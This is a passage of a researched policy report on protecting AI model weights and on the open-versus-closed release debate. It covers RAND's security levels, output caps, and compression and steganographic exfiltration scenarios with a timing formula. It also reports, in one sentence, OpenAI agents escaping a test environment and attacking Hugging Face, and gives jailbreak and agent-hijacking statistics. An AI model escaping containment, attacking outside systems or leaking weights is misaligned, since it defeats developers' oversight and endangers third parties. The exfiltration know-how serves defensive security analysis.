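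The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, and much less about what states can do, which matters most for the most dangerous models. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, partly because many of its national security experts said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Five security levels

RAND used the scores to define five security levels, each named for the attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

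| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additional measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, prompt software updates, a second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, physical security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage locations, software that makes copying hard, background checks, approval by two people |
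| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network or purpose-built chips, armed guards, constant supervision of staff |

From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a state may have many unknown software flaws ready to use. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, since armed guards can't stop a thief from copying weights left unprotected on a forgotten server.

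In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It expected some of the work to take years and probably to need help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed proposals, and a company that adopted every SL4 measure could not be sure of stopping the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

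### Progress since 2024

RAND has since become more optimistic about securing facilities that run already trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build such facilities to SL5 now, with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction.

Such a facility would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so the plan does not cover chatbots with millions of users. Because the facility would only run finished models, the developer would still have to protect the weights wherever it trains the model. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping.

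Others are trying to turn the levels into standards. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). In July, the US standards agency NIST released a draft threat and gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Data centre construction is moving faster than this work. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, warns that companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate and that these are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

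### Fewer copies, fewer people and two approvals

The simplest precaution is to keep fewer copies of the weights. Each copy gives an intruder another target, and the security team can monitor only the copies it knows about. At SL3, researchers can't make copies for their own convenience, and nobody can read the whole file directly. Researchers instead use software that runs the model and returns results. This software has to be carefully designed. If it had a function that revealed any one chosen weight, an attacker could call it repeatedly to get them all.

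Some developers may not yet follow this advice. *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

RAND's security levels also limit how many people have access. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a cap on what they can take out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. These limits leave fewer employees whom an attacker could usefully bribe, blackmail or impersonate. Some of the experts said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

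Two-person authorisation limits what the remaining insiders could do alone. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve copying the full weights. An attacker with one stolen account can then propose a malicious change but not put it into effect. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that someone who controls two employees' accounts cannot approve a change overnight before others see it. An emergency override that skips the second approval would defeat these protections.

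### Encrypting weights in use

Companies routinely encrypt stored files, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. An intruder who controls the server then can read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, which even the server's administrator cannot read.

RAND's version works as follows:

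1. The protected area generates an encryption key and never releases it.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with that key.
3. The hardware checks that the program asking for the weights is one that the developer has audited and signed.
4. That program decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answer.

The experts overwhelmingly supported this measure, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for commercial use on the processors that run large models. Those processors also lacked protection against physical tampering. Anthropic has since published design principles for such a system, covering both customers' data and the model, but the principles are not evidence that Anthropic runs Claude this way.

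Confidential computing protects the weights only if the audited program has no flaws that leak them. It also does nothing to prevent distillation, since customers still receive the model's answers.

### Limits on outgoing data

The measures described so far are meant to keep attackers away from the weights. A limit on outgoing data is meant to stop an attacker who has already reached the weights from sending them out of the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however clever the attack.

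This works because the weight files are so large. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The table shows how long an attacker would need to send out that file if they could use the whole allowance. The last column assumes that the attacker first compresses it to 1 bit per parameter, or 350 gigabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1.4 terabytes | 350 gigabytes |
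|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 megabyte a second | 16 days | 4 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's cap for an isolated SL5 network) | 28 months | 7 months |
| 5% of the file a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |

RAND gave the SL5 cap as a fixed number, so for a model of this size it is looser than the SL4 cap. However, several people also have to review and approve anything that leaves an SL5 network.

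Such limits are much harder to apply to a popular service. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the answers total about 3 terabytes, more than twice the size of the weights. A cap of 5% a year would stop the service almost at once, unless the developer divided the service among thousands of separately capped installations. This may explain why RAND's experts had a heated debate about the limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to the service.

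*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways to make tighter limits practical. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress the answers before sending them out and lower the cap to match. The developer could also keep its most capable model behind a very strict limit and have it answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full replies to customers.

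### Compression and slow leakage

Attackers can also compress weights to make them easier to steal. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a company compresses a model to make it run quickly, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They claim that this allows 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss.

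The compression figures are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each, so 16-fold compression means about 1 bit per parameter. For a developer that already stores its weights at 4 bits each, that is only a fourfold reduction, as in the last column above.

The experiments were also small. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% on a general knowledge test before compression and 54.9% after compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and repair. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, because its weights changed little when they compressed it that far, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

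RAND had already advised developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file in memory, and to set their limits accordingly. For the 1.4-terabyte model, a cap of 5% of that smaller size would allow 7 gigabytes a year, and the 350-gigabyte version would take 50 years to steal at that rate.

A patient attacker can also hide the weights in the service's normal answers. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues analyse, the attacker already controls the server, opens many customer accounts, and makes the model choose its words so that they encode pieces of the file. The number of days this takes is:

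**T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)**

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 200,000 accounts, a tenth of the output carrying hidden data, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. Their assumptions give these results:

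| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression | Chance of escaping detection, without and with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% and 83% |
| Ten pages and one image | 118 days | 4 days | 89% and 99.6% |

A single image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, so a developer could slow it considerably by generating images on machines that have no access to the language model's weights.

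The results depend heavily on the chance of detection, which is a guess. If it were 1% a day, the 188-day theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues also treat that chance as fixed, although 200,000 accounts behaving strangely would presumably attract more attention than 200. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, close to the level at which their small model lost 8 percentage points.

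*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that developers look for hidden data by checking the model's outputs for signs of tampering. It also recommends that every message leaving the server match an incoming request, so that an intruder can't send data unprompted.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records in the weights when and where the developer made each copy. It survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark cannot prevent a theft, though it could help an owner prove one and work out which copy the thief took.

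### What developers claim

Developers' public commitments mostly state what kind of attacker they plan to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it put into effect in May 2025, was aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, not at states that target the company specifically. RAND's SL3 has roughly the same aim. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* names Anthropic as a company that limits outgoing data.

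Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends higher RAND security levels for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security for models that reach its High capability level. Readers can compare Google's targets with RAND's measures, but the targets don't show which measures Google has put in place.

Outsiders have little evidence beyond these statements. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, and at SL4 it tells them to keep important details secret. A private test by outsiders would be more convincing. RAND recommends giving a skilled outside team the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and letting the team try to steal the weights. The company could publish who ran the test, which attacker they imitated and whether they succeeded without revealing how the defences work. The frameworks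 are not evidence that anyone has done this.

Researchers have mixed impressions of current practice. According to RAND, most leading developers "might already be implementing" the kinds of measures its lower security levels require. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which shows that a leading developer's isolation can fail. That environment was not for storing weights, so the incident is only indirect evidence of how well OpenAI protects them.

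Companies may also have too little reason to spend more on security. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft and falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security. This is a reason to doubt voluntary promises, especially about SL4 and SL5, which slow research the most.

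### Stolen designs and stolen weights

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is often cited as evidence that AI companies are vulnerable to theft. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors at first said he had copied over 500 confidential files to his own cloud storage in the year starting in May 2022. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Published descriptions of the stolen material do not mention model weights.

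While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that planned to build similar computing systems. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he had an intern use his identification card to make him appear to be at the office.

A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese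 entities linked to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

The case shows that an employee could copy secrets for nearly a year at a company with a large security staff. It is weak evidence on whether he could have taken a model. Prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages, which would come to around 6 megabytes as plain text. At a limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending that text out would take six seconds, compared with 16 days for the 1.4-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect designs.

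Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's method to knowledge of how AI systems are designed. They find 44 attack vectors and explain that a valuable idea may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, so that few employees know a complete design. This hinders researchers, who normally make progress by discussing their work.

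Stolen weights are a more immediate misuse risk than stolen designs, because the thief doesn't have to train a model. Stolen designs mostly help organisations that could already train large models.

The known losses of weights from leading developers did not require a break-in. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked, referring to the LLaMA and Mistral leaks described earlier. In one of MITRE's exercises, a Microsoft team copied a model from inside a company's network, so a break-in can work against at least some systems.

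A lack of public cases would not show that leading developers' weights are safe. RAND notes that most campaigns by persistent hacking groups go undiscovered for years. A government that had stolen a model could use it privately, and the developer might learn of the theft only if a copy became public.

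## Public positions on open and closed release

Companies and officials have had to take positions on open weights without good evidence on many of the points above. Their public statements show what they want and which reasons they find persuasive, but are poor evidence of who is right. A long list of signatures doesn't make a claim about security more likely to be true, and many signatories have money at stake.

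### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 22 July, according to the blog AI Central, a group representing 179 startups and investors wrote to the White House defending access to foreign open models. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading closed developers were warning policymakers about powerful open models.

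Two days later a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter in favour of open weights. The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX. The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

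OpenAI signed the letter on 25 July, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital. The letter doesn't commit signatories to publish anything, so OpenAI could sign it and keep its best models closed, although signing looks like a reversal. OpenAI had told Axios that it supported wider access within a national framework, but didn't explain how that would work. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the late signatures of OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as a sign that the letter requires little of anyone.

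Most of the parties have an obvious commercial interest:

| Party | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells the chips that run both open and closed models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out the computers on which many customers run open models |
| Palantir | Signed | Sells software built around models, and is making custom open-weight models for US agencies with Nvidia |
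| Startups | Wrote their own letter | Pay less when they can use open models |
| OpenAI | Warned about powerful open models, then signed | Sells closed models and publishes some weaker open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models that compete with cheap open ones |

A company usually gains when the things its customers buy alongside its product become cheaper. If models are free, customers have more to spend on Nvidia's chips. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter whose joke implied that Nvidia and Microsoft keep their own software closed, namely Nvidia's drivers and Windows. There are also political ties. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave $26 million to a group that supports President Trump, whose administration would decide on any restrictions.

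These interests are a reason to check the arguments but not to dismiss them. A startup that wants cheap models is biased, but its savings are also one of the benefits the letter's supporters defend.

### The case for open weights

The economic case for open release is mainly about competition. The developer of a closed model sets its price, while any company with enough servers can offer an open model to customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A business can then use a cheap open model for routine work and pay for a leading closed model only for difficult tasks.

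Dean Ball of OpenAI has argued that open models threaten the investment needed to build leading models. In reply, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says he can't claim both that the most advanced models have a large, valuable lead and that open weights will destroy the reason to invest in them. This reply is not quite decisive, because a lead of a few months could be valuable to customers and still be too short for a developer to recover the cost of training. Truth on the Market finds another objection more plausible, that a state-backed competitor is selling below cost to damage American industry, but calls this an argument about trade.

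Open weights also give users more control. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and no provider can withdraw the model or change how it behaves. If the hospital improves the model with its own data, it keeps the improvement. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that only an open model can really belong to its user. A customer of a closed model depends on the company's permission, which matters more if people come to need AI for most of their work.

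The same argument applies to political power. If a few companies run all the capable models, they can decide what everyone else may do with them, and a government can pressure those companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the harm that government restrictions on open models could do to innovation and liberty a greater risk than the models' security problems. The letter's signatories add that having only a few closed providers creates a few points of failure, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

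Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a serious problem for research because scientists can study and modify open models more freely. Structured access would only partly meet researchers' need to do this.

The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, in which many people can inspect the code and correct mistakes. Mowshowitz replies that most of the safety benefits of open software don't carry over to open weights. A programmer can find, understand and rewrite a faulty line of code, but nobody can read and correct billions of weights this way. Outsiders have found important faults in open models by testing them, as Hossain and colleagues did, so the comparison works better for finding faults than for fixing them.

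### The argument about China

Many American supporters of open weights argue that if American companies stop publishing models, users will switch to Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. The Chinese models also tend to have fewer legal restrictions. Among open releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

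Some of these models carry risks for their users. When CAISI tried common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025, it complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked. Openness alone doesn't explain this, because OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study.

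R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes a similar case, but overstates how close China and the United States are. It puts the Chinese model GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models, at about a fifth of the price. In the tests described earlier, GLM-5.2 was at least three months behind the best closed models.

The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States requires of its own developers. This is a strong argument against withholding an American model that is no more capable than the best Chinese open model, since attackers could use the Chinese one instead. The argument is weaker for an American model that is well ahead, because publishing it would give attackers capabilities they can't get from existing open models. China's lead in open models is a reason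 for American companies to publish competitive models, but not necessarily their best ones.

A ban on Chinese models would also be difficult to define. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American firm running such a model on its own servers, or to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved. It recommends punishing harmful conduct instead of prohibiting the software. Punishment can deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it will do less to deter a foreign criminal whom the police can't identify.

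### The case for restriction

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a release cannot be undone and a model's safeguards are easy to remove. This would matter little if models could do little harm. It matters more now that developers have begun to limit access to their own most capable models, because anyone who publishes an equally capable model gives everyone the functions those developers restrict. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and OpenAI reserves Astra's full hacking functions for a small group.

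Mowshowitz expects open models to match Mythos's abilities within a year. He sees three possible responses: fix enough software flaws in time, accept the damage, or find a way to make the open models safe. He considers the third impossible and expects a mix of the first two.

Developers of closed models also depend heavily on protections outside the model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points to Anthropic's separate filter for answers about biological weapons, which the company added because people can get around any model's refusals. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out such a filter. If a developer doesn't consider refusals enough to protect its closed model, they are unlikely to be enough on their own for an open model with the same abilities.

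Mowshowitz also argues that withholding a model could leave people freer than releasing it. If anyone can download a model that helps to kill large numbers of people, governments may try to prevent disasters by monitoring what everybody does with their computers. This argument depends on the model being extremely dangerous, and he admits that the level of ability at which open models become dangerous has turned out to be higher than he expected.

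Some people who worry about open weights don't support a ban. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) calls these models wonderful, terrible and inevitable. Alexander says most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral.

### Anthropic's reply

On 27 July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some markets.

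He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. This risk doesn't depend on whether the government's models are open, since the most dangerous one might be secret. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will themselves act against human interests. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, but argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce them, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

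Amodei instead asked for three measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

All three could benefit Anthropic. AI Central points out that the first two would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and protect its investment in training. Quartz (2026) notes that Anthropic had complained to the US Senate a month earlier about what it called the largest known distillation attack, allegedly by Alibaba. Required tests would burden Anthropic too, and Amodei would exempt startups' and universities' less capable models.

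The same test could still have very different consequences for open and closed models. If two models are equally able to help with biological weapons, the closed developer can add filters, check its customers and still sell its model, while the open developer may have no comparable safeguard except withholding the weights. Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. Alexander calls the statement ambiguous because Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A testing rule might then prevent the release of the best open models without banning open models as a category.

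Tech Policy Press also argues that any justification for government review of closed models applies to open ones. Reviewers could test an open model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would answer the common objection that there is no point in checking safeguards that anybody can remove in minutes.

Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly over their claim that wide access to capable models helps defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Even a very fast programme of vaccines and other defences would take years.

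### Proposals between the two

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes making a model more open only as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models would remain free to download. For a model that exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as medical databases do with patients' records. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a form of structured access. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

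The sandbox is the more convincing half of the proposal. Checking credentials did not prevent LLaMA's weights from leaking. A system of tiers also needs agreed thresholds, which did not exist when the proposal appeared in July 2025. Tse and colleagues found them still missing in 2026. Under the proposal, government institutes such as AISI would develop them with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

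The leading American AI developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, an exemption from competition law's limits on cooperation between rivals, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, which favours competition and wants American AI to spread, would have Congress grant it on condition that the developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. American companies now publish open models when they choose to, so businesses can't plan around the next one.

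These American models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they help competitors copy the developers' best work. The Manhattan Institute believes such models are possible but admits that the range of models that qualify may be narrow. Epoch estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a competitive release could be only a few months behind the developer's best model. If that best model were the developer's first dangerous one, a slightly older model might still be safe. But once Chinese open models are dangerous, no American model could be both safe and competitive in the abilities that cause the danger.

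The two proposals therefore handle uncertainty differently. Under the tiers, a developer that can't show a model is safe must restrict it. Under the safe harbour, a developer promises regular releases in return for a benefit, so it has a reason to want each evaluation to end in approval. The evaluators would need to be independent of developers and of officials who want American models to gain users.

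### What surveys show

Many polls cover AI, but they provide limited evidence on this question. The weakest example is *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), which reports an online poll by a Chinese state broadcaster. In it, 82.1% of participants thought restricting foreign AI companies or open models in the name of national security or intellectual property would ultimately harm AI as a whole. The 4,717 participants were internet users who chose to respond within 24 hours. The reported statements also favour one answer. One is that the supposed threat from Chinese models is really about American control. The result can't be used to estimate what any wider population thinks.

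The startups' letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council notes that the founders came from the network of the coalition behind the letter. The figure suggests that a ban would affect many of these companies, but the share may be different among businesses in general.

Two polls with better samples covered AI more broadly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 American adults, weighted to represent the population. Most worried that people would use AI to harm others. They wanted to slow its development, not stop it, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,741 registered voters. When asked to choose,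 they preferred regulation even if the country might lose its lead.

Neither result shows whether the public wants companies to publish weights. Someone who supports regulation might think it should require more openness, and someone who wants to beat China might favour either open or closed models. A useful survey would first explain that an open model is cheaper and more private to use, but that its developer cannot withdraw it once it is published. It would also ask separately about models with different abilities, since a person might reasonably support publishing a translation model but oppose publishing one that can break into hospital computers.

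### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle, or at least narrow, several of these disputes.

| Disputed claim | For and against | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access helps defenders more than attackers | The signatories for, Amodei doubtful | Exercises in which attackers and defenders use the same model, with separate results for each field |
| Materials, equipment and practical skill, more than written advice, are what prevent people from making biological weapons | Wilson Center for, Amodei worried that models will change this | Larger laboratory trials using current models without their refusals |
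| Publishing weights makes it easier to develop safeguards | The signatories for, Amodei doubtful | Counts of the faults outsiders could find only with the weights, and of the users who then installed a corrected model |
| Restricting American releases moves users to Chinese models | Manhattan Institute and R Street Institute for | Changes in downloads and traffic after American companies release or withhold models |

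Amodei says testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. But tests of existing models can't show how capable future models will be, and much of the dispute is about that. Mowshowitz thinks most supporters of open weights don't expect AI to become much more powerful than it is now. If they are right, cheap and private access is very valuable and the worst dangers may never appear. But a policy that works well for today's models could fail badly within a few years if AI does become much more powerful.

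People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about what to do. Some would accept more cybercrime in exchange for models that no company or government can take away, while others would give up that independence to avoid even a small chance of a catastrophe. They may also differ on whether to trust a few regulated companies with great power, and on how much they value an advantage over China.

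Alexander does not campaign for a ban on powerful open models, although he doubts they can stay legal in the long run. He expects criminals to cause some serious but limited harm first, after which governments would act quickly. Until then, he thinks, supporters of open weights deserve the chance to show that defenders can cope. He acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small disaster before a large one. Waiting also has a drawback, because a ban passed after the first disaster would stop new releases but leave the model that caused it on people's computers.

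## How release restrictions are written and enforced

Some developers and governments have written rules about who may have a model's weights, and unlike open letters, these rules can be binding. Most of them apply to the developer before it publishes the weights, and hardly any can affect a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Several of the rules measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training a leading model may take about 10^26 operations. The table starts with private rules.

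| Rule | What triggers it | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Does it reach downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework, 2025 | Meta judges a model's risk to be high or critical | Release, or further development | Meta | No |
| Licence with rules on use, such as Llama's | Using the model | Military use, crime and other listed purposes | The developer, in court | On paper, if the developer can find the user |
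| Gated download | A request for the file | Who gets it from the official page | The developer and the hosting site | No |
| US diffusion rule, withdrawn in 2025 | 10^26 operations, if the weights are unpublished | Sending weights abroad or to foreign nationals | Commerce Department | No |
| US order to Anthropic, 12 to 30 June 2026 | A letter naming the models | Foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department | There were no public copies |
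| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with more duties above 10^25 operations | No ban on release, but duties to document, test and secure | European Commission | It can order a recall but can't delete private copies |
| China's interim registration, since October 2026 | Exporting a listed technology | Exporting without registering first | Commerce ministry | No |
| China's draft list, licence required | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking | Transferring weights abroad without a licence | Commerce ministry | No |
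| China's draft list, prohibited | AI that generates malicious code, above set thresholds | All exports | Commerce ministry | No |

### Developers' own thresholds

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 mattered because the company was then the leading American publisher of open weights. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If Meta judged that a model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe, it would rate the risk "high" and keep the model within a small research team until it had reduced the risk. If the model would enable an attack nobody could otherwise carry out, Meta would rate the risk "critical" and stop developing the model.

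A framework like this binds only the company that wrote it, which can also change it. The best-documented case of a developer applying its own threshold to an open model is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which delayed the release but did not prevent it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision rested on OpenAI's internal standards, without external oversight. That is a little harsh, since outside reviewers did change some of the tests, but none of them could have stopped the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, so withholding gpt-oss would have achieved little.

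### Licences and gated downloads

A licence attaches conditions to a model. Meta's licences for Llama forbid military use and a list of criminal uses, and they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The conditions also apply to fine-tuned versions, so in principle a licence covers every copy.

To enforce a licence, the developer has to learn of a breach, identify the person responsible and sue in a country whose courts will act. Just Security recounts that in November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not take the model back. Within days, Meta made an exception to those rules for American defence agencies and their contractors.

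There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for breaking an open model's rules on use. The law might not help much, because a program produces the weights and they may not qualify for copyright. The developer would then have to rely on contract law against people who may never have agreed to the contract. A licence can still influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it won't deter a criminal who is already breaking more serious laws.

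Some capable open models have no such conditions. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

On a gated download page, the user has to accept the licence, give a name and sometimes wait for the developer's approval. This gives the developer a list of people to warn if it discovers a flaw. But an approved user can post a copy elsewhere. After the LLaMA leak, Meta got some copies removed through takedown notices but couldn't stop users from sharing the model directly with each other.

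### Why US export law stops at publication

The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods, software and technical knowledge. Giving a foreign employee in the United States access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to the employee's country.

The export regulations generally exclude published software and technology, meaning material that anyone may obtain and pass on, for instance from a public website. Posting weights for everyone therefore takes them outside the regulations, but sending the same file privately to one foreign customer might require a licence. A gated download may not count as published, because the developer chooses who gets it.

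Exempting published material from licensing makes little sense if the purpose is to keep a dangerous model away from foreign attackers. It makes more sense for ordinary knowledge, because a licence can't stop a foreign government from reading what is in every library, and scientists could hardly work if they needed permission to publish.

The Biden administration kept the exclusion when it first tried to control weights in January 2025. Its "diffusion rule" mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, and no open model was known to have reached the threshold. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download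 a better one. As open models improved, the controls would have covered fewer closed models.

The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

### The order of June 2026

A year later, the Commerce Department controlled two models without writing a general rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had used such letters in 2022 to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic and that it covered any export or re-export of the Mythos and Fable models, and any transfer of them within a foreign country. It also covered access by any foreign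 person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

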